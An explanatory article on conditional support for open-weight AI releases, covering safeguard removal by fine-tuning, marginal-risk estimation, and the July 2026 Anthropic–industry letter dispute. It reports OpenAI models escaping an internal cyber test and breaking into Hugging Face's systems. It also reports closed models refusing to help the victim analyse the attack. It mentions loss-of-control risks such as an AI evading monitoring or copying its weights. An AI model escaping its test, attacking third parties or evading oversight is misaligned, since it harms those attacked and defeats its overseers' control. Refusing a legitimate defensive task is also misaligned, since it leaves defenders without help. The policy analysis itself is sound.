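# Support among AI safety advocates for open-weight models below dangerous-capability thresholds

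## What open weights are, and what the conditional position says

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model's weights stay with its developer, and everyone else can use the model only through a service such as ChatGPT. Many people who worry about catastrophic risk from AI think open-weight release is acceptable, and often good, for models below some level of danger, and that developers should hold back only the models above it. This position can be called conditional openness. *Our position on open-weights models*, published in July 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses typical wording when it describes open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good".

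### Weights, code and fine-tuning

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that runs them. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model performs well, and from then on they determine the model's output for a given input. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) estimated that the largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released that year, cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train. Renting the chips to run the finished model cost about $4 an hour, so anyone who has the weights can get most of the benefit of the training without paying for it.

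People often call open-weight models "open source", but that term has a stricter meaning. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires developers to also publish the code that prepared the data and trained the model, share whatever training data the law allows, describe the rest, and let everyone use, study, modify and share the result. The Initiative's volunteers found that Pythia and OLMo met this standard and that Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral did not. The difference matters less for catastrophic risk, because a licence will not deter someone who plans a serious crime, and a competent programmer can write the code that runs a set of weights. Seger and colleagues therefore set licences aside and used "open-source" for any model with public weights and a public architecture (the model's structural design), as did many participants in the 2023 debate.

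Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. A developer continues training the finished weights on a much smaller set of examples, such as legal documents or conversations in a language that the original developer neglected. This costs a tiny fraction of what the first training run cost. Companies use fine-tuning to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that declines harmful requests, and someone else can use it to remove those refusals.

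### What a developer gives up on release

A company that runs a closed model can train it to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor for patterns of abuse, and close abusers' accounts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why none of these measures is reliable after an open release.

When a developer releases a model's weights, the first thing it loses is control over the safeguards. Filters run outside the model, so a user with a private copy can leave them off. Seger and colleagues report that in the image generator Stable Diffusion, this meant deleting a single line of code. Refusal training is built into the weights, but fine-tuning can undo it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a research team that removed the safety training from the largest Llama 2 chat model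 for less than $200 of computing. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken refusals. Closed models share part of this weakness, since another team removed a closed model's protections through its developer's own fine-tuning service. However, a developer who runs such a service can inspect the training data and turn a customer away.

The developer also can no longer see how people use the model, because a copy on a private computer sends no record back. This hampers both research and enforcement. Casper and colleagues point out that outsiders struggle to learn how far open-weight models have spread and what people use them for. A lack of reported disasters is therefore weaker evidence of safety for open-weight models than for closed ones, because someone keeps logs of how closed models are used.

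Finally, a release is permanent. After outside testers found that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to the old version. It could not do the same for users of its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model but cannot make anyone adopt it. Seger and colleagues add that a safety fix, unlike an ordinary software update, often removes abilities, so the users who most need it have a reason to refuse it.

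All this makes an open release riskier than a closed release of the same model, but not necessarily dangerous, because a weak model is still weak without safeguards. Supporters of the conditional position therefore assume that the safeguards will fail and ask what the model could do without them.

### Two families of risk, and the benefits on the other side

The more familiar risk is misuse, in which people use a model to do harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Advocates of conditional openness usually want to set the threshold at larger harms. Seger and colleagues were concerned with "extreme risks", by which they meant significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society, through new biological or chemical weapons or cyberattacks on critical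 infrastructure. To indicate the scale, they cited a definition that specifies tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Other laws would have to deal with the considerable harm that falls below such a high threshold.

The other risk is loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts against the people who run it, for instance by evading their monitoring, acquiring money and computing power, or copying its own weights elsewhere. People disagree about whether open release makes this worse. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) leave it out of the list of risks in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* because they see no substantial evidence that open release increases it, and they commit to adding it if such evidence appears. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models.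 The exemption looks generous, because a developer who discovers that a closed model misbehaves can switch it off everywhere, but nobody can do that for downloaded copies. Anthropic wants tests before release to cover alignment (roughly, whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended) as well as cyber and biological misuse.

Few people in the debate deny that open weights also have benefits. Some safety research, especially the study of what happens inside a model, requires the weights. For example, the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers examine a system close to the frontier (the most capable models of the day). Lower prices are another benefit. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the costs of pairs of models on cybersecurity tasks that both could solve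 every time. At advertised prices, Anthropic's closed Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. The gap was smaller between Opus 4.6, at $15.17, and Z.AI's GLM-5.2, at $6.12.

Some users care more about privacy and control than price. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone. A business can build on one knowing that no provider will alter or discontinue it, and speakers of a small language can adapt one without waiting for a large company to take an interest. Not everyone can run the largest open-weight models, however, because they require substantial computing power and skill. Tse and colleagues observe that this limits misuse of those models mostly to well-resourced actors. It also keeps many universities and small firms from benefiting from them.

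### The charge about power, and the rule offered in reply

The objection that has most shaped the conditional position is political. If only closed models may be powerful, a few companies and the governments that license them decide who may use powerful AI and on what terms. Emad Mostaque, who led Stability AI when it released Stable Diffusion, defended the release as an alternative to control by a "centralized, unelected entity". Others suspect a commercial motive. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, quoted by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, complained that lobbyists for large companies were telling politicians that AI is dangerous enough to need licences. He said some of those companies would rather not compete with open source. The accusation was still current in August 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported a dispute in which the investor David Sacks wrote that Anthropic's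 chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes frontier AI "is too powerful to distribute".

Conditional openness is one reply to this charge. Its supporters say that most models can safely stay open and only a few need to be held back. In its simplest form, the position is that releasing a model is acceptable as long as D < T, where D is the danger the release would add and T is the threshold, the most added danger that society should accept.

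People can accept the conditional position and still disagree about any given model, because the position leaves several questions open. It counts only marginal risk, the harm beyond what people could already do with existing tools, so the size of the risk depends on which tools are included in the baseline. Proposals also differ on whether to draw the line by capability, by the computing power used in training, or by closeness to the frontier. Someone then has to test the model as an attacker would have it, with its refusals removed and some harmful fine-tuning added.

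The fourth is duration. D can change after a release, because better fine-tuning methods can make an old model more dangerous and better defences can make it less so. The last is the guarantee. Someone who fears concentrated power will want to know what stops the people who set T from lowering it once open-weight models threaten their business or their authority.

*Thoughts on open source AI*, a forum post from the Llama 2 period, turns the rule into a procedure based on computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the affected parties first and publishes later. Before releasing a model, a developer would have evaluators use fine-tuning and outside tools to look for significant new harms it could enable. The developer would disclose what they found and help make society robust against it, and could then release the weights. Llama 2 would pass at once because the author thought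 it enabled no significant new harm, while a model that could turn rocks and air into a black hole would never pass. For models between these extremes, the procedure sets no deadline. Google gave the world 90 days to stop using a broken cryptographic function, but an AI developer might have to wait a decade for a defence.

The author also warns other safety advocates against a fixed T. A model that would be catastrophic today may come out later, when defences are stronger, some of them built on still more capable closed models. The post's example is an imagined open-weight model that stays two years behind the best closed one, about the gap the author saw at the time. AISI's 2026 tests put the gap in cyber capability at four to seven months, which leaves much less time to build those defences.

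A commenter replied that the procedure would probably amount to a ban, because the list of possible new harms is endless, small developers could not afford the evaluations, and nobody would have a reason to certify that society was ready. The author, who claimed to endorse the post only about 50 per cent, had already granted much of this, writing that if dangerous models arrive before the defences do, the plan is "a ban on open source AI with extra steps". If progress is slower, the plan means little more than testing a model and then releasing it. The rule itself favours neither outcome, and much of the dispute over it is about which one to expect.

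### The 2023 origin

Seger and colleagues gave the fullest early statement of the position in a paper with more than twenty authors, published in September 2023 by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. Meta had released Llama 2 two months earlier, while OpenAI and Anthropic were keeping their best models closed.

The authors wrote that open release had so far brought substantial net benefits for most software and AI. In a footnote, they said they were not claiming that existing models were already too risky, and they declined to predict how risky the next generation would be. Elsewhere, however, they called it prudent to assume that the next generation could be capable enough for some extreme risks. The two statements are compatible, because taking a precaution against a risk does not require predicting it. But a reader who feared restrictions could fairly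 take the second as a sign that the authors might not accept open release for long.

They would withhold, "at least initially", any highly capable model whose risks outweighed the benefits of opening it. Their examples were models that could materially assist the development of biological or chemical weapons, enable successful attacks on critical national infrastructure, or make manipulation highly effective. A threshold based on danger alone simplifies this position, because it leaves out the benefits. Such a model might become safe to open as defences improved.

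They also responded to open-source programmers who say that openness makes software more secure. They agreed that it often does for ordinary software, since a flaw is usually easy to patch and an automatic update carries the patch to everyone. Flaws in a large AI model seldom have a clean fix, because nobody fully understands how the model works inside. Even when there is a fix, nobody can push it to copies that have already been downloaded. They tentatively concluded that openness would tend to favour attackers more in AI than in software, though the balance would vary from model to model.

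The paper also listed alternatives, grouped by what people want openness for. For outside scrutiny, it suggested independent auditors, rewards for members of the public who report safety failures, and staged release, in which a developer offers successively larger versions through a service and observes the effects of each before offering the next. For research, it suggested deeper access through special interfaces, or gated download, which gives the weights only to vetted groups. For spreading control over AI, it suggested citizens' assemblies, democratically selected oversight boards and regulation by elected governments.

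They were candid about the weaknesses, and acknowledged that companies might use safety concerns as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage. A company may choose a friendly auditor, and researchers who depend on its permission are not fully independent. Gated download had already failed once in public, when the weights of the first LLaMA, which Meta had restricted to approved researchers, leaked within a week. Of the substitutes they proposed for open release, those meant to spread control resemble it least. An open-weight release gives people the model itself, whereas an assembly or a regulator gives them a say over a model that somebody else still holds.

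## Anthropic's July 2026 statement and the industry letter it answered

The events behind Anthropic's statement began on July 16, 2026, when Beijing-based Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones at a lower price. Moonshot said it would release the weights on July 27. On July 20, Axios reported in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) that some US officials wanted to restrict Chinese open-weight models and had tried before.

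In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, which would in effect have barred Americans from accessing their models without a licence. The White House had considered an order allowing US companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who did not want to stifle innovation stopped these plans, but some of those officials had since left. Axios's sources, most of them anonymous, disagreed about what would come next. One expected procurement rules, Entity List threats and public pressure on companies that used the models, but no outright ban.

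Over the following days the administration narrowed its complaint. Officials said they supported open weights but accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's model Fable through distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions would be "on the table", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). OpenAI president Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been trained on his company's systems.

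On July 24, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Twenty-five companies and groups, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation, signed the letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which did not mention China or Moonshot. Tom's Hardware noted in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) that none of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model. The model developers among them already published their weights.

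OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the letter's initial signatories. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that these three would gain the most from a crackdown. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, which made that interpretation harder to defend.

News reports give very different numbers of signatories because the list grew quickly. It had more than 50 names by July 28, including Amazon's, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the figure at 235 on August 2. Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has more than 270 names as of August 3, and Microsoft has since stopped adding to it. Anthropic never signed the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own post late on July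 27.

### What the signatories argue and concede

The signatories compare open-weight models to open-source software, which now runs most of the internet. They expect open-weight models to widen access, give customers more control, and increase competition among chipmakers, cloud companies, application developers and the companies that train models.

The letter's signatories ask the government to provide more computing power for startups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The word "premature" leaves room for later restrictions, but the signatories do not say what would justify them.

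The signatories also concede that a release cannot be undone. They write that open weights "carry real and distinct risks" because a developer loses control of the weights on release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength. They add that closed models have their own dangers. Someone can break into them or misuse them, they can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and relying on a few of them concentrates the risk in a few points of failure.

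### What Amodei accepts and what he asks for

Amodei accepts most of the economic case. In the post, which Anthropic published under his name, he agrees that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He calls models without dangerous capabilities a public good because they cost nothing beyond the computing power needed to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers. He also writes that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models as a category.

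Amodei's argument against a ban starts from two dangers. He worries most that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for lasting military superiority or for repression at home. This danger is the same whether or not the government publishes its models' weights, and he thinks the worst model might be one trained in secret for the army and the security services.

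He also worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may add to these risks, for the reasons that Casper and colleagues and others give. But the ban under discussion would have stopped American businesses from using Chinese models, and people planning a biological attack are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses.

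He proposes three measures instead. The first is to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to act against smuggling. He argues that China makes too few chips of its own to overtake American models without these imports.

The second is a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation". In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains another model to give similar answers. Companies routinely do this to make small, cheap versions of large models. The administration objects to large, covert operations that use fraudulent accounts or break an American company's terms of service. Amodei worries that because distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, Chinese companies can use it to get around part of the limit on chips. He believes it can bring them to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it.

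The two texts take similar positions on distillation. The signatories defend it as a normal technique, accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value" from closed models are a legitimate concern, and want targeted legal remedies. Amodei says he wants the same. Neither text settles which kinds of copying are unlawful, and the law is unclear. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), considers breach of contract the strongest legal theory in most cases, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Open-model advocates fear that officials who treat distillation as theft will also restrict models developed without it.

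Both measures would affect open-weight models, though neither mentions them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), saw "a huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones. If chip controls and action against distillation work, open-weight models will be weaker than they would otherwise be. Amodei considers this a gain because it slows the training of models outside the reach of American law. Masnick (2026) disagreed in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, complaining that Anthropic wants to ban everything that makes such models good.

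The third measure is mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. It is the only one of the three that directly applies the conditional position, because it would sort models by capability. Amodei writes that testing should determine whether open models pose extra risk and whether developers can reduce it.

### The two claims in dispute

Amodei rejects two factual claims in the letter: that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. The word "necessarily" is his. The signatories wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, but they stated without qualification that open models broaden defensive capability.

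The claim about safeguards combines two questions: whether openness helps people invent protections, and whether those protections reach the copies people are using. The signatories have a good case on the first, since some safety research needs the weights. On the second, the comparison with open-source software works against them, for the reason Seger and colleagues gave in 2023. A discovery made on an open-weight model may therefore help the next model, or closed models, more than the model researchers studied. Amodei does not separate the two questions either, although he mentions research on modular training as one promising way to make open models safer.

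On attackers and defenders, the signatories could point to a recent attack that closed weights had not prevented. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that commercial closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the records of the attack because the material looked dangerous, so the company turned to open models that it could run itself. OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals for the test, and Mishcon de Reya point out that the attacking models therefore had fewer restrictions than the ones available to the victim.

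The episode is good evidence that refusals designed for the general public can leave defenders without help when they need it. It is weaker evidence that the most capable models should be open to everyone, because a developer could instead give vetted defenders a closed model with fewer restrictions. Mishcon de Reya prefers a similar approach, which it calls tiered access. One incident also cannot show how many attackers would benefit if the most capable models were open.

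As an example, Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon. Defence against such a virus would take years even in the best case, and he cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. A defender with the same model would still have to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine.

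Both examples could be right. Broad access might help defenders in computer security, where they can use a model immediately to find and repair flaws, and help attackers in biology, where the slow part of defence is physical. Mishcon de Reya doubts that it helps defenders even in computer security, since an attacker needs only one weakness and a defender has to cover them all. If the balance differs between fields, a model's hacking skills could be safe to release while its biology skills are too dangerous, and a general verdict on openness would be of little use.

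The practical disagreement is about what to do under uncertainty. The signatories favour rigorous evaluation and "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants the tests done before release. These demands are compatible if harm in a laboratory test counts as demonstrated. If only harm in the outside world counts, the proof will come after people have downloaded the weights, and the signatories themselves say a release is hard to reverse.

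### What the post leaves open

Amodei does not define "sufficiently capable", either by a level of skill or by an amount of computing power. He does welcome industry proposals that would entirely exempt less capable models, "such as those from startups and academia", which suggests a threshold somewhere near the top of the market. But a company's size is a poor guide to the strength of its models, since Moonshot is itself a startup.

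He also does not say who would run the tests or what would happen to a model that failed. Anthropic's other proposals from that summer partly answer these questions. About five weeks before Kimi K3 appeared, the company proposed giving the US government standing authority to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a developer's global revenue, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). It also supported a version of a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

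Repeated testing suits closed models better than open ones, because a developer can withdraw a closed model that fails a later test. Oversight of open weights therefore depends almost entirely on the test before release, and a developer who reads the post alongside the earlier proposal can expect that a model that fails this test could not be released. Anthropic opposes a ban on open-weight models but has asked for the government to have the power to block individual models. These positions are consistent, and together they would allow open release under conditions that the government could enforce. They also explain why Anthropic's statement that it had never advocated a ban did not reassure critics.

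Foreign models are a harder problem, because the US government cannot stop a company in Beijing from publishing weights. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that access to the American market could depend on passing the tests. This would keep American businesses from using a Chinese open-weight model that failed, but by Amodei's own reasoning that does little to stop misuse. He accepts that effective testing would have to be global and involve the Chinese government. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. Without such cooperation, mandatory tests would constrain American developers of open-weight models and leave their Chinese competitors free to release theirs.

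Amodei described support for testing as close to a consensus. For open-weight models that was optimistic, because the voluntary review framework the White House settled on about a week later does not cover them.

Anthropic appears not to have set out a more detailed position since. The only marked change to the post, dated July 28, credits the company AE Studio as a partner in the modular training research. The same day, Amodei and other AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. As Willison describes it, the petition concerns the speed of frontier progress and leaves open which weights a developer may release.

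### Who stands to gain

Many of Anthropic's critics thought the company was protecting its business. On July 19 David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". An anonymous source in Axios' report said that leading AI companies or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. Amodei's denial is false if Anthropic was one of those companies, but the source did not name them, and "their allies" could include almost anyone.

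Amodei acknowledges that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would shield American AI companies from competition, and replies that this "has never been my goal". Readers cannot verify his goals, but he opposed the measure that would have helped Anthropic most directly, at a time when it sold only closed models and was preparing to go public. However, each of the measures he supports would also help the company. Chip controls and action against distillation would weaken its Chinese competitors, and a large company can afford safety tests more easily than a small open-source team can.

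Mishcon de Reya take this last objection seriously but think exempting smaller developers is the right way to address it, provided that AI companies do not set the thresholds on their own. They are less sympathetic to the complaint about distillation, because AI companies have themselves been sued for training on allegedly pirated books. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one such case, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

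The signatories have business interests too. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) argues that everyone who spoke against a ban had a business reason to do so, even if some of the concern was genuine. Nvidia sells the chips that open-weight models run on. OpenAI and Anthropic are large customers of Nvidia but are trying to depend on it less, partly by designing their own chips, and companies that run open-weight models could replace them as customers. Replit, a software company that builds on other developers' models, would pay less for those models without a ban. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure".

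OpenAI's motives are harder to understand. It earns its money from closed models, and shortly before the letter appeared, it and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Forlini suggests OpenAI may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer. The administration had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market in June, and OpenAI had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. Signing was also easy because the letter does not commit anyone to releasing weights. Google, which keeps its strongest models closed, could point to Gemma, its family of open-weight models.

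Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, signed the letter that Anthropic refused to sign. Amazon had put $8 billion into the company before announcing another $5 billion and up to $20 billion more.

These interests matter mainly for the choice of threshold, because a company that sells closed models profits from a low threshold and one that sells chips profits from a high one, and each can defend its preference on safety grounds. They are weak evidence about whether a given model would help someone make a virus.

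## How the extra risk of a release is calculated

A model's ability to help someone make a virus matters to a release decision only if that person could not have got the same help elsewhere. The conditional position therefore counts only marginal risk, which has a simple formula:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. For one type of attack, it is roughly the number of people who try in a year, times the share who succeed, times the damage each success causes. A release could raise any of these figures, for instance if people who would otherwise have given up use the model to try. The extra risk is the resulting change in expected harm, which can be negative if the model helps defenders more than attackers.

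*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to estimate the numbers. Analysts first estimate each part of an attack scenario for a world without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review. Then they estimate how the figures change once attackers have a model. This works less well for loss of control, which has no historical rate to start from. In his forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tries to estimate the effect of open-weight models in deaths, but most people in the debate use words such as "low" and "considerable" rather than numbers.

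### Six steps, with phishing as the example

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of marginal risk. Its 25 authors included academics as well as staff of Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations that publish open models. They adapted a method from computer security and divided it into six steps. Spear-phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email tailored to one person, shows how the steps work.

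An analyst first identifies who would attack, how, and with what resources. One threat might be a small gang that uses an open-weight model to write thousands of emails, each mentioning the recipient's employer and colleagues. The analyst would assess a state intelligence service separately, because it can already pay people to write such emails.

In the next two steps, the analyst describes the world without open-weight models. The analyst first estimates the existing risk, which is how much criminals already steal using emails they write by hand or with other tools. The analyst then assesses the existing defences, such as spam filters, security warnings and laws against fraud.

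The analyst looks for evidence of marginal risk only at the fourth step, and a demonstration that the model writes convincing emails is not enough. Kapoor and colleagues point out that email and operating-system filters can catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it. A filter that blocks the sender's address, for example, stops a message however well it is written. The marginal risk is the additional theft from messages that get through and fool people who would have spotted a cruder one.

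The analyst then considers how easily defenders could respond to this additional risk, perhaps with AI-based detectors. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions. An estimate for phishing might assume that filters will keep improving, or that the cost of running a model will limit how many emails a gang can send. If that cost falls sharply, someone has to redo the estimate.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. Julian Hazell's 2023 study of spear-phishing, for example, did not cover existing defences or provide evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues added that such gaps do not make a study wrong. However, a study with these gaps cannot show by itself whether open models increased the danger.

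They also made two preliminary assessments of their own. They judged the marginal risk low for software that automatically finds security flaws. Attackers already had free tools for this, defenders could use the same models with better access to their own systems, and the team knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded with an open model. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, even though the existing risk was high. A single bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such images with older techniques. But people could fine-tune open image models to depict a specific person, and non-experts found these tuned models much easier to use than Photoshop.

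The first of these verdicts is now out of date. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, judged that the company's closed model Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. AISI's tests put open-weight models only months behind closed ones in cyber capability. The method still applies, but an analyst would have to use new evidence.

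Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their method is not enough to decide whether to release a model. It does not weigh risks against benefits, it covers only dangers that someone has already thought of, and their analysis leaves out AI takeover. Analysts have also been slow to use the method. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. They also wrote that a comparison on release day does not establish how much harm will follow, and they want specified events to trigger a new comparison. Casper and colleagues still consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

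### The choice of baseline

The formula gives different answers depending on what "without the release" means. An analyst who compares a model with web search will attribute to the release all the help a chatbot can give that a search engine cannot. Comparing the model with closed models removes much of that difference, because people can already get the same help from a paid service. How much it removes depends on the closed models' safeguards. An open-weight model adds a lot of risk if equally capable closed models reliably refuse dangerous requests, but less if anyone can talk them out of refusing. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a closed release is safe.

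The last option is to compare the model with open-weight models that people have already downloaded. This usually gives the lowest estimate of extra risk, since new models tend to be modest improvements on old ones. OpenAI compared its open-weight model, gpt-oss, with both open and closed competitors in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

The estimated extra risk of an open release depends on which models it is compared with. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 scored 32 per cent in government tests, while GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model, scored 24. By that comparison, K3 seems to add to what attackers could download. It seems to add nothing when compared with the strongest models, which fully exploited an average of 20 out of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser,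 while K3 fully exploited none. This second comparison understates what an open release adds, because the testers had switched off the safeguards of the American closed models. The public gets those models with safeguards on, so an ordinary attacker can do less with them than the test results suggest.

To illustrate the differences with invented numbers, suppose that one kind of attack would kill 10,000 people, and that after a new open-weight model is released, the chance of such an attack is 3 per cent a year.

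| What people would have without the release | Yearly chance of an attack without it | Added by the release | Expected extra deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search and no AI models | 1.0% | 2.0 points | 200 |
| Closed models with safeguards, no open-weight models | 1.4% | 1.6 points | 160 |
| Closed models and the last open-weight model | 2.9% | 0.1 points | 10 |

The same model causes 10 extra deaths a year if the comparison includes earlier open-weight models, and 160 if it doesn't. Both figures are correct, but they apply to different decisions. A developer deciding whether to release this one model should use the bottom row, because nobody can recall the earlier models and holding back the new one would save only 10 lives a year. A government deciding whether to permit open models of this kind at all, before any exist, should use the middle row.

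### How small steps add up

Using the developer's comparison to make the government's decision causes problems because small increases in risk add up. Suppose a rule forbids any release that adds more than 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack. If the chance starts at 1.4 per cent and sixteen successive releases each add 0.1 points, every release passes, but the chance rises to 3 per cent. The total increase is eight times the limit for a single release, so the rule would have forbidden one release that caused the same increase.

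If R₀ is the risk before the first release and Rₙ the risk after the last, the individual steps always add up to the whole distance:

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀

The extra risk of a release is measured against a baseline that includes earlier releases. If a threshold T applies to each release separately, total risk can therefore grow to any level through a series of releases that each add less than T.

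Two competing companies with similar unreleased models can each argue that its own release would add almost no risk because the other is about to publish. If both act on this argument, both models come out and the risk rises, even though each company calculated its own contribution correctly.

Gradual release has an advantage over a sudden jump because defenders get time to adapt and people may notice early harm before it becomes severe. The sum above already includes this advantage, since better defences lower R between releases, but the defences have to arrive at least as fast as the models do.

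One remedy is to fix the baseline at a date and measure every later model against it. But that baseline would gradually stop reflecting the choices people actually have. If very dangerous models are already on thousands of computers, a rule with an old baseline would forbid another model of the same strength, and society would lose its benefits without becoming much safer. Another remedy is to limit the total extra risk from all releases. The first companies to publish would then use up the allowance, and someone would have to refuse the next company even if its model looked harmless.

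### How OpenAI and Meta count other companies' releases

OpenAI and Meta each use both kinds of baseline in their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which capabilities require strong safeguards before the company deploys a model. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with what they could do with the tools available in 2021. That was before ChatGPT's release, so OpenAI cannot argue that a model falls below the threshold because other chatbots give the same help.

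The baseline changes, however, when OpenAI decides how strong its safeguards must be. Its internal safety group then considers the risk that other developers' models already pose. A separate clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a competitor develops or releases a High or more dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what happened and judge that lowering them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

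The requirement that OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the competitor's is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it is weak when the competitor has released open weights. Almost any working filter on a closed service would be more protective than safeguards that users can remove. OpenAI would find it hard to use the clause for an open release of its own, because users could remove those safeguards just as easily. A dangerous open-weight release elsewhere could therefore justify weaker safeguards on ChatGPT more easily than it could justify another open-weight release.

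OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was still using the policy to classify Astra two weeks later.

Meta's April 2026 version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, contains no similar permission to relax. It covers only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that people could not bring about with existing tools if they had no general-purpose AI. Like OpenAI's 2021 date, this keeps other companies' chatbots out of the baseline. But Meta also evaluates a "reference class" of comparable models, including other companies' models, and its definition of an uplift study gives the comparison group access to existing AI models. Someone who already has a strong open-weight model will gain little from a slightly better one, so this kind of study measures only what the new model adds to existing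 ones.

Meta also changed how much weight it gives to other companies' models. In its February 2025 policy, the main test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a competitor's equally capable model would have been a reason to answer no. In the 2026 version, the main test is whether the model would "substantially contribute" to one, which is possible even if other models would too. Meta also softened the consequence for a high-risk model from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations".

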